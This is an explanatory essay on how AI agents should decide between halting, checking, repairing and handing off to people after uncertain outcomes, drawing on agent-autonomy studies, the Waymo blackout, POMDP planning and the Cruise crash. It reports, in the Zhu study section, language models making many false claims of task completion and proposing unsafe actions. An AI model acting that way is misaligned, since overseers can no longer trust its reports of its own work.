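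Most of these obstacles produced clear errors. A timed-out request is harder to recognize as a reason to ask, because the agent can run a check that seems conclusive. Many of Limbo's agents did this instead of asking the operator. None of the three benchmarks on this topic includes GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

### How often coding agents pause in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people use Claude Code. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message. Experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking every step. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and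 more often than users interrupted it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in sessions that open-source developers chose to publish. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%. Users also corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages. The two studies cover different groups of users and may count questions differently, so neither gives a reliable rate for agents in general.

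Anthropic acknowledges that the rates also don't show whether agents pause at the right moments. In its data, the most common reason for a pause was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Others included gathering diagnostic information (21%) and asking for passwords or access (12%). Uncertainty about what an action had done wasn't among the common reasons, though some of the diagnostic pauses may have involved it.

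### People who are slow, absent or out of practice

A person may take hours to answer, or may know less than the agent. HiL-Bench and Limbo probably overstate how much asking helps in practice, because their simulated humans have the answers and always reply.

People can also lose the ability to help. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation takes away the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the hard parts. Operators who only supervise an industrial plant lose the skills they need to control it because they don't practice them. They also can't watch effectively for rare faults, since even a motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens.

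Human operators also need time to understand what a system is doing. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once can do so only on minimal information. A database administrator whose agent has run every migration for two years would be in this position if they got a message at 3 a.m. that a migration had stopped halfway.

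Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practice on a simulator. Similarly, people who supervise agents could do some of the routine work themselves and rehearse repairs on a copy of the system. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, Bainbridge recommends doing it automatically, which leaves the person time to think.

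The argument predates AI agents and draws mainly on factories and aircraft. A modern agent can explain what it has done and answer questions, which the control systems of 1983 couldn't. But its explanations help less if the agent is confidently wrong, since a supervisor who is out of practice is also less likely to notice the mistake.

### When Waymo's cars all asked at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's transport regulator that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait until they get an answer.

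The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was smaller.

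Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The stop count, from Waymo's filing, includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is the number of stops, not cars.

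The delays still had serious effects. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and emergency workers waited 53 minutes on one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants but declined to tell the city how many cars each one covered.

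The power cut also affected mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo doesn't name this as a cause, but an agent can lose contact with its supervisors in the same emergency that makes it need them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This fits Waymo's explanation, because each car's request was reasonable on its own.

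Agents that depend on the same service can all need help at once if it fails. Suppose a company has 500 agents, each of which asks for help once in an eight-hour day, and a person takes three minutes to answer. The requests take 25 hours of work in total, and four people have 32 hours available, so they can keep up if the requests are spread out. But if a payment service fails and all 500 agents ask at once, the last one waits more than six hours.

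Hiring enough people for the worst day would be very expensive. It is better to group requests with the same cause, so that one person can decide for all of them. Waymo has since added an alert for spikes in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Remote workers also have to answer some requests in a particular order. Smith points out that stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if workers handle each car separately.

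### What to do while no answer comes

An agent that asks for help should already have a plan in case nobody answers. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, an agent can ask a question with a fixed set of answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. This works well for minor choices, but after an unknown outcome, the default has to be safe in every state that is still possible. In the running example, the agent could say that it won't send the charge again if it hears nothing, but it can't treat silence as permission to resend it.

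While it waits, the agent can continue with unrelated work and repeat any read-only checks. If the missing charge appears, it should tell the recipient at once, since they may be about to act on the earlier message. If nobody has accepted the handoff after a set time, the agent should contact someone else. The handoff message should mention any option that is about to expire, such as resending a request while the service still has its idempotency key.

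Waiting isn't safe in every system. Cruise's car would have done less harm if it had waited for a remote worker before moving, but Waymo's cars caused harm by waiting in intersections. If a delay could do damage, people should decide in advance what the agent may do alone. For example, an agent halfway through a migration might be allowed to put the application into read-only mode, which would stop new changes even if the agent didn't know which records it had converted. This would help only if the application could still read both the old and new record formats.

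When an answer arrives, the agent should check the state again before acting on it. A manager may read a message from the night before and approve a new charge at 9 a.m., but by then the original charge may have gone through or a colleague may have canceled the invoice.

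## Choosing between halting, checking, repairing and handing off

Halting can leave work undone, checking may be inconclusive, repairing can do damage, and handing off takes up someone's time. An agent can compare these options using ideas from planning under partial observation, the study of how to act without seeing the whole state.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building that sometimes rolls too far and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. Its model, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, what the robot is likely to observe there, and what reward it gets. The model treats actions that change the world and actions that gather information the same way, because every action does some of both.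 For example, stopping to ask the way delays the robot, and driving into a dead end gives it information.

### Belief sets and probabilities

After the timeout in the running example, the agent's belief set (the states compatible with what it has observed) contains "never executed", "executed" and "in flight".

Kaelbling and colleagues also give each state *s* a probability b(s). After action *a* and observation *o*, the new probability of a state *s′* is

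b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum over every earlier state *s* is the chance that the action led to *s′*. The agent multiplies this sum by the chance of seeing *o* in *s′*, then divides by the denominator so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for "never executed", 0.4 for "executed" and 0.1 for "in flight". It checks an up-to-date list of charges and finds nothing, which rules out "executed". The other two states would both produce an empty list, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The probability that the request is in flight rises from 10% to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, so the agent should now consider a late charge more likely than it did before the check.

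Kaelbling and colleagues warn against acting only on the most probable state, because an agent also needs to account for how unsure it is. Here the most probable state is "never executed", so an agent that relied on it would resend the charge immediately.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that no amount of reasoning over a raw transcript can replace a belief updated by Bayes' rule, the formula above. This claim seems too strong for an example with three states. A language model can list three states in a sentence, though it may not keep the list up to date through a long task.

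### What a check is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action under belief *b*, and let b_y be the belief after answer *y*. The value of a question *q* is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

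The agent asks a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. There is no benefit if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer.

Dong and colleagues had the language model estimate the probabilities itself. On tasks such as diagnosing an illness or recommending a flight, their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand for each condition. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no task involved an action with an unknown outcome. The method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a check that is useful only in combination with another, such as a second check after a wait.

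### The timed-out charge in numbers

Suppose that a duplicate charge costs 100, a missing charge 20, a handoff 5 and a look at the list of charges 1, in arbitrary units. The agent's options then have these expected costs:

| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resend without a key | (0.4 + 0.1) × 100 | 50 |
| Check, then resend if nothing is there | 1 + 0.1 × 100 | 11 |
| Stop | 0.5 × 20 | 10 |
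| Hand off | 5 | 5 |
| Check, then hand off if nothing is there | 1 + 0.6 × 5 | 4 |
| Resend with the original key | | About 0 |

The usual advice, to check and then resend, is far better than resending blindly but slightly worse than doing nothing. If the first request had a key, the agent should resend the request with the same key. Otherwise it should check and then hand off.

Without a key or a check, the agent's best option is to hand off, at a loss of 5. With the check, it still has a 60% chance of needing to hand off, so the expected loss from handing off falls to 3. The check therefore reduces that loss by 2, but running it adds a loss of 1. If the service could also report whether a request was pending, the agent would always know whether to finish, wait or resend, and the query would remove the full loss of 5.

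If there were nobody to hand off to, the ordinary check wouldn't help. After an empty list, resending and stopping would each have an expected loss of about 17. The list has a 60% chance of being empty, so the average loss with the check would be 10, the same as stopping without it.

Let *p* be the chance, after an empty list, that the request is in flight. Resending without a key costs 100p and handing off costs 5, so resending is better only if

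p < 5/100 = 5%

The actual figure is 17%. For it to fall below 5%, the initial chance that the request is still in flight would have to be below about 2.6%, assuming the initial chance that the request never executed is still 50%.

The threshold is the cost of a handoff divided by the cost of a duplicate. If a duplicate cost 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.5%. If the only person available were asleep and a handoff cost 20, it would rise to 20%, and resending would be better than waking them. Making people easier to reach therefore also gives an agent less reason to risk a duplicate.

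These results depend on several assumptions besides the invented numbers:

- The list of charges is up to date.
- The person who takes over always finds the right answer. If they knew no more than the agent and just resent the charge, a handoff after an empty list would cost about 22.
- The first request carried the key, and the service still has it stored.
- A resent request doesn't time out as well.
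- Nothing depends on the unpaid record or the unsent receipt. In practice, finding the charge lets the agent finish both, so the check is worth more than 2.

### Ruling out unsafe actions first

Minimizing expected cost means accepting some chance of serious harm if that harm seems unlikely enough, and the probability estimates may be little more than guesses. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents*, Zhu and colleagues therefore designed their software to reject any action that would cause a new violation in even one state in the belief set, however improbable. Violations include duplicates, unauthorized changes and steps taken in the wrong order. The software uses probabilities only to rank the remaining actions, first by the chance of finishing the task with proof, then by how much of the task would get done, and then by cost.

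In the running example, the agent may not resend the charge without a key or mark the invoice as paid under this rule. It may check, wait, hand off or resend the charge with a valid key. The software declares a task complete only if the task is complete in every possible state and will stay complete after any pending requests take effect.

The rule suits an agent that can list what may have happened but doesn't know how likely each possibility is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) relies on a proof that, for a common type of safety requirement, whether a safe strategy exists depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is. Filtering actions first and planning among the rest isn't new either. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) does this for robots.

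Zhu and colleagues tested their planner, which looks up to six steps ahead, on 37 simulated cases. They compared it with three simpler methods that used the same safety filter: two sets of fixed rules and one method that looked a single step ahead. Each method completed 28 cases. The planner incurred slightly lower simulated fees than the main set of rules (188 units against 192), but it took 9.5 seconds to choose its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules. An earlier version completed only 27 cases. In the one it missed, it had to remove an old configuration and activate a new one, but it kept waiting until the deadline had passed.

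No method completed the three cases in which the service offered no way to look up what had happened. In one of them, the action had worked, but the evidence couldn't show it.

The researchers then tested whether the planner's advice helped two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each model handled 29 cases twice, once with only the evidence and once with both the evidence and the planner's recommended next action.

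| | Evidence only | With the planner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with proof | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Proposals the filter rejected as unsafe | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

Whenever a model succeeded without the advice, it also succeeded with it. The filter was active in both conditions and prevented harm in both, so the advice mainly helped the models get the work done. Even with the advice, 45% of the proposals were unsafe, which is a good reason to have the filter.

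The study doesn't show that agents need a planner. Fixed rules completed as many cases on their own, so advice based on them might have helped the models just as much, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this. They also gave the software a full list of the ways each simulated service could respond, including to later retries, but a real payment service wouldn't provide such a list.

### When no action is safe

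Requiring an action to be safe in every possible state can rule out every action. Carr and colleagues note that a filter designed only to avoid bad states may block all actions and leave the agent stuck. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) describes a method that returns "Failure" if no strategy can guarantee safety. An engineer can use that result when designing a system, but it doesn't help a car already in traffic choose an action.

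Sometimes more evidence solves the problem. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves that if a safe strategy exists for a set of possible states, one also exists for every smaller set within it. Ruling out a state therefore never removes a safe option and may add one. If the charge turns up in the list, the agent can safely mark the invoice as paid. But options can disappear while the agent is checking, for example if a key expires.

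Developers can also reserve the absolute rule for severe harms and treat the rest as drawbacks to weigh. They might forbid charging a customer twice, for example, but count sending a colleague a duplicate notification as a minor drawback. If some harm has already happened, Zhu and colleagues require only that the next action add no new violation, so the agent can still contain the damage.

If every option still risks serious harm, someone has to choose the least bad one. This resembles a heuristic decision in a database, where an operator or program forces a transaction to commit or roll back without knowing which is right. People should set the policy for such choices in advance where they can, and the agent should record that it guessed.

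### What waiting costs

The example gave the agent no option to wait. In Li's tests with variable delays, 12% of the late requests took effect within a minute, 50% within five minutes, 62% within 15 minutes and 82% within an hour. If the charge followed the same pattern, waiting before the check would change the odds like this:

| Wait before checking | Chance of an in-flight request after an empty list |
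|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 1 minute | 15% |
| 5 minutes | 9% |
| 15 minutes | 7% |
| 1 hour | 3.5% |

Only the one-hour wait brings the chance below the 5% threshold. Waiting an hour, checking and then resending if necessary has an expected cost of 2.8, plus the cost of the delay. Checking at once and then handing off costs 4, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than 1.2. Zhu and colleagues' rule would still forbid resending, because the request could be one of the 18% that take longer than an hour.

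*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) accounts for delay in a simpler problem, where a model can answer a question from memory or look something up first. Looking something up multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor of at most 1. If the factor is 0.9, a model that is 95% sure should answer immediately, because its expected reward is 0.95 and searching first would earn at most 0.9.

The wait for a handoff can also change from hour to hour, as it did for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut. An agent should therefore base its choice on the current wait, if it can find that out.

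### When the true state isn't in the belief set

Neither comparing expected costs nor applying a safety filter can protect an agent that is confidently wrong. If the agent never considers that the charge may still be processing, then when the list of charges comes back empty, it calculates the expected cost of resending as 0 instead of 17, and resending also passes the filter.

An agent is more likely to consider a possibility if it appears in the agent's tool descriptions. When Li removed every mention of delays in the services' records from these descriptions, the share of episodes with duplicates rose from 22% to 34%.

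Carr and colleagues' guarantee against entering a bad state holds only if the model includes every change that can occur. Including impossible changes does not weaken the guarantee, so listing too many possibilities is safer than listing too few. But a longer list makes it more likely that no action will be safe in every case.

An omitted state doesn't always produce the kind of contradiction that makes Zhu and colleagues' software stop. An empty list of charges, for example, could also mean that the request never executed. The software therefore treats a request with no known time limit as unresolved, however long it waits.

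The Cruise collision shows the value of a safeguard that works even when the system misunderstands what happened. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the car began pulling over about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Two seconds later, a front wheel spun because the trapped pedestrian was impeding the car. The car never recognized that she was there, but it detected that it wasn't moving normally and stopped after 20 feet. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

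### An order of questions

An agent rarely has reliable numbers to calculate with, but the example suggests an order in which it can ask questions:

1. Will harm grow while the agent works out what to do? If so, it should first limit the harm with a step that is safe in every possible state, such as pausing the payment reminders.
2. Can it repeat the original action harmlessly? If the request had a key that is still valid, it should resend the request with that key.
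3. Can a read-only check tell the possible states apart at a reasonable cost? If so, it should check. If the service has a known time limit for requests, it should wait until the limit has passed.
4. Is there a next step that is safe in every state that remains possible? If so, it should take that step and check the result.
5. If not, it should leave the uncertain work alone, hand it off and continue with anything unrelated.

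The agent should limit harm first because every other step takes time. It should use the key before checking because using the key takes almost no effort and works even if the agent doesn't know what happened. It should check before handing off because checking reduces the loss by 1 unit on average in the example, but if the check itself added more than 2 units of loss, the agent should hand off immediately. Whenever the agent relies on its list of possible states, it should also consider what else could explain the evidence.

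*OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, sets a default for each type of operation instead. After a timeout, an agent may repeat a read-only query, but it should look up the status of a submission before sending it again. The lookup uses the original request's identifier and can distinguish an unfinished request from one that never started. If the payment service offered such a lookup, the expected cost in the example would fall to 1, so checking first would be nearly as good as using a key. *OpenAgenet* also rules out automatic retries after an explicit error about the request's inputs or authorization, because the same request would probably fail again.

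### A half-finished migration

Suppose an agent is converting the prices of 10,000 products in an online shop from dollars to cents by multiplying each price by 100. It updates 100 products at a time, and the command for products 4,001 to 4,100 times out.

The harm is already growing, because customers are placing orders while the shop's software misreads either the converted prices or the unconverted ones. Pausing orders is safe whichever prices the agent has converted, but it loses sales, so the shop's owner should decide in advance whether the agent may do it.

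The agent can't safely repeat the command, because a $12 product whose price is already stored as 1,200 cents would end up at 120,000 cents, or $1,200. If the migration had written the new prices to a separate column and kept the old ones, the agent could have safely recalculated the new prices, and the second question would have been enough to decide what to do.

Checking the current prices isn't enough either, because a price of 1,200 could belong to a $12 product that the agent has converted to cents or a $1,200 product that it hasn't. To tell them apart, the agent needs a copy of the old prices. It also has to make sure that the command isn't still running. This is easier than with a payment service, because databases can usually list the commands in progress.

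If the agent has a copy of the old prices, it can identify the unconverted products and finish the job. Zhu and colleagues' methods completed both of their partial-batch cases similarly, by redoing only the missing items, but their simulated service handled each item as a separate operation. If the agent has no copy, it should keep orders paused and hand the problem to someone who may be able to find the old prices elsewhere.

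### A moving vehicle

A self-driving car that hits something it can't identify has to act before it knows what happened. Braking to a stop is usually the best way to limit the harm on a city street, but a sudden stop on a freeway might cause another collision, so there may be no action that is safe in every case. The car has no time to work through a list of questions, so its designers have to answer them in advance.

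Once the car has stopped, it has more time. Cruise's remote workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, but by then it was already pulling over. Suppose that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for those few seconds. Moving off at once would be better only if the chance that someone was under the car was below 0.01%. The car had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, so there was no basis for assuming the chance was that low.

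The car should therefore have stayed where it was and asked for help. But it would have done so only if the possibilities it was considering had included a person under the car. The designers could have ensured this with a rule that, when a pedestrian disappears near the car, the car must treat them as possibly underneath it until it has evidence of where they went.
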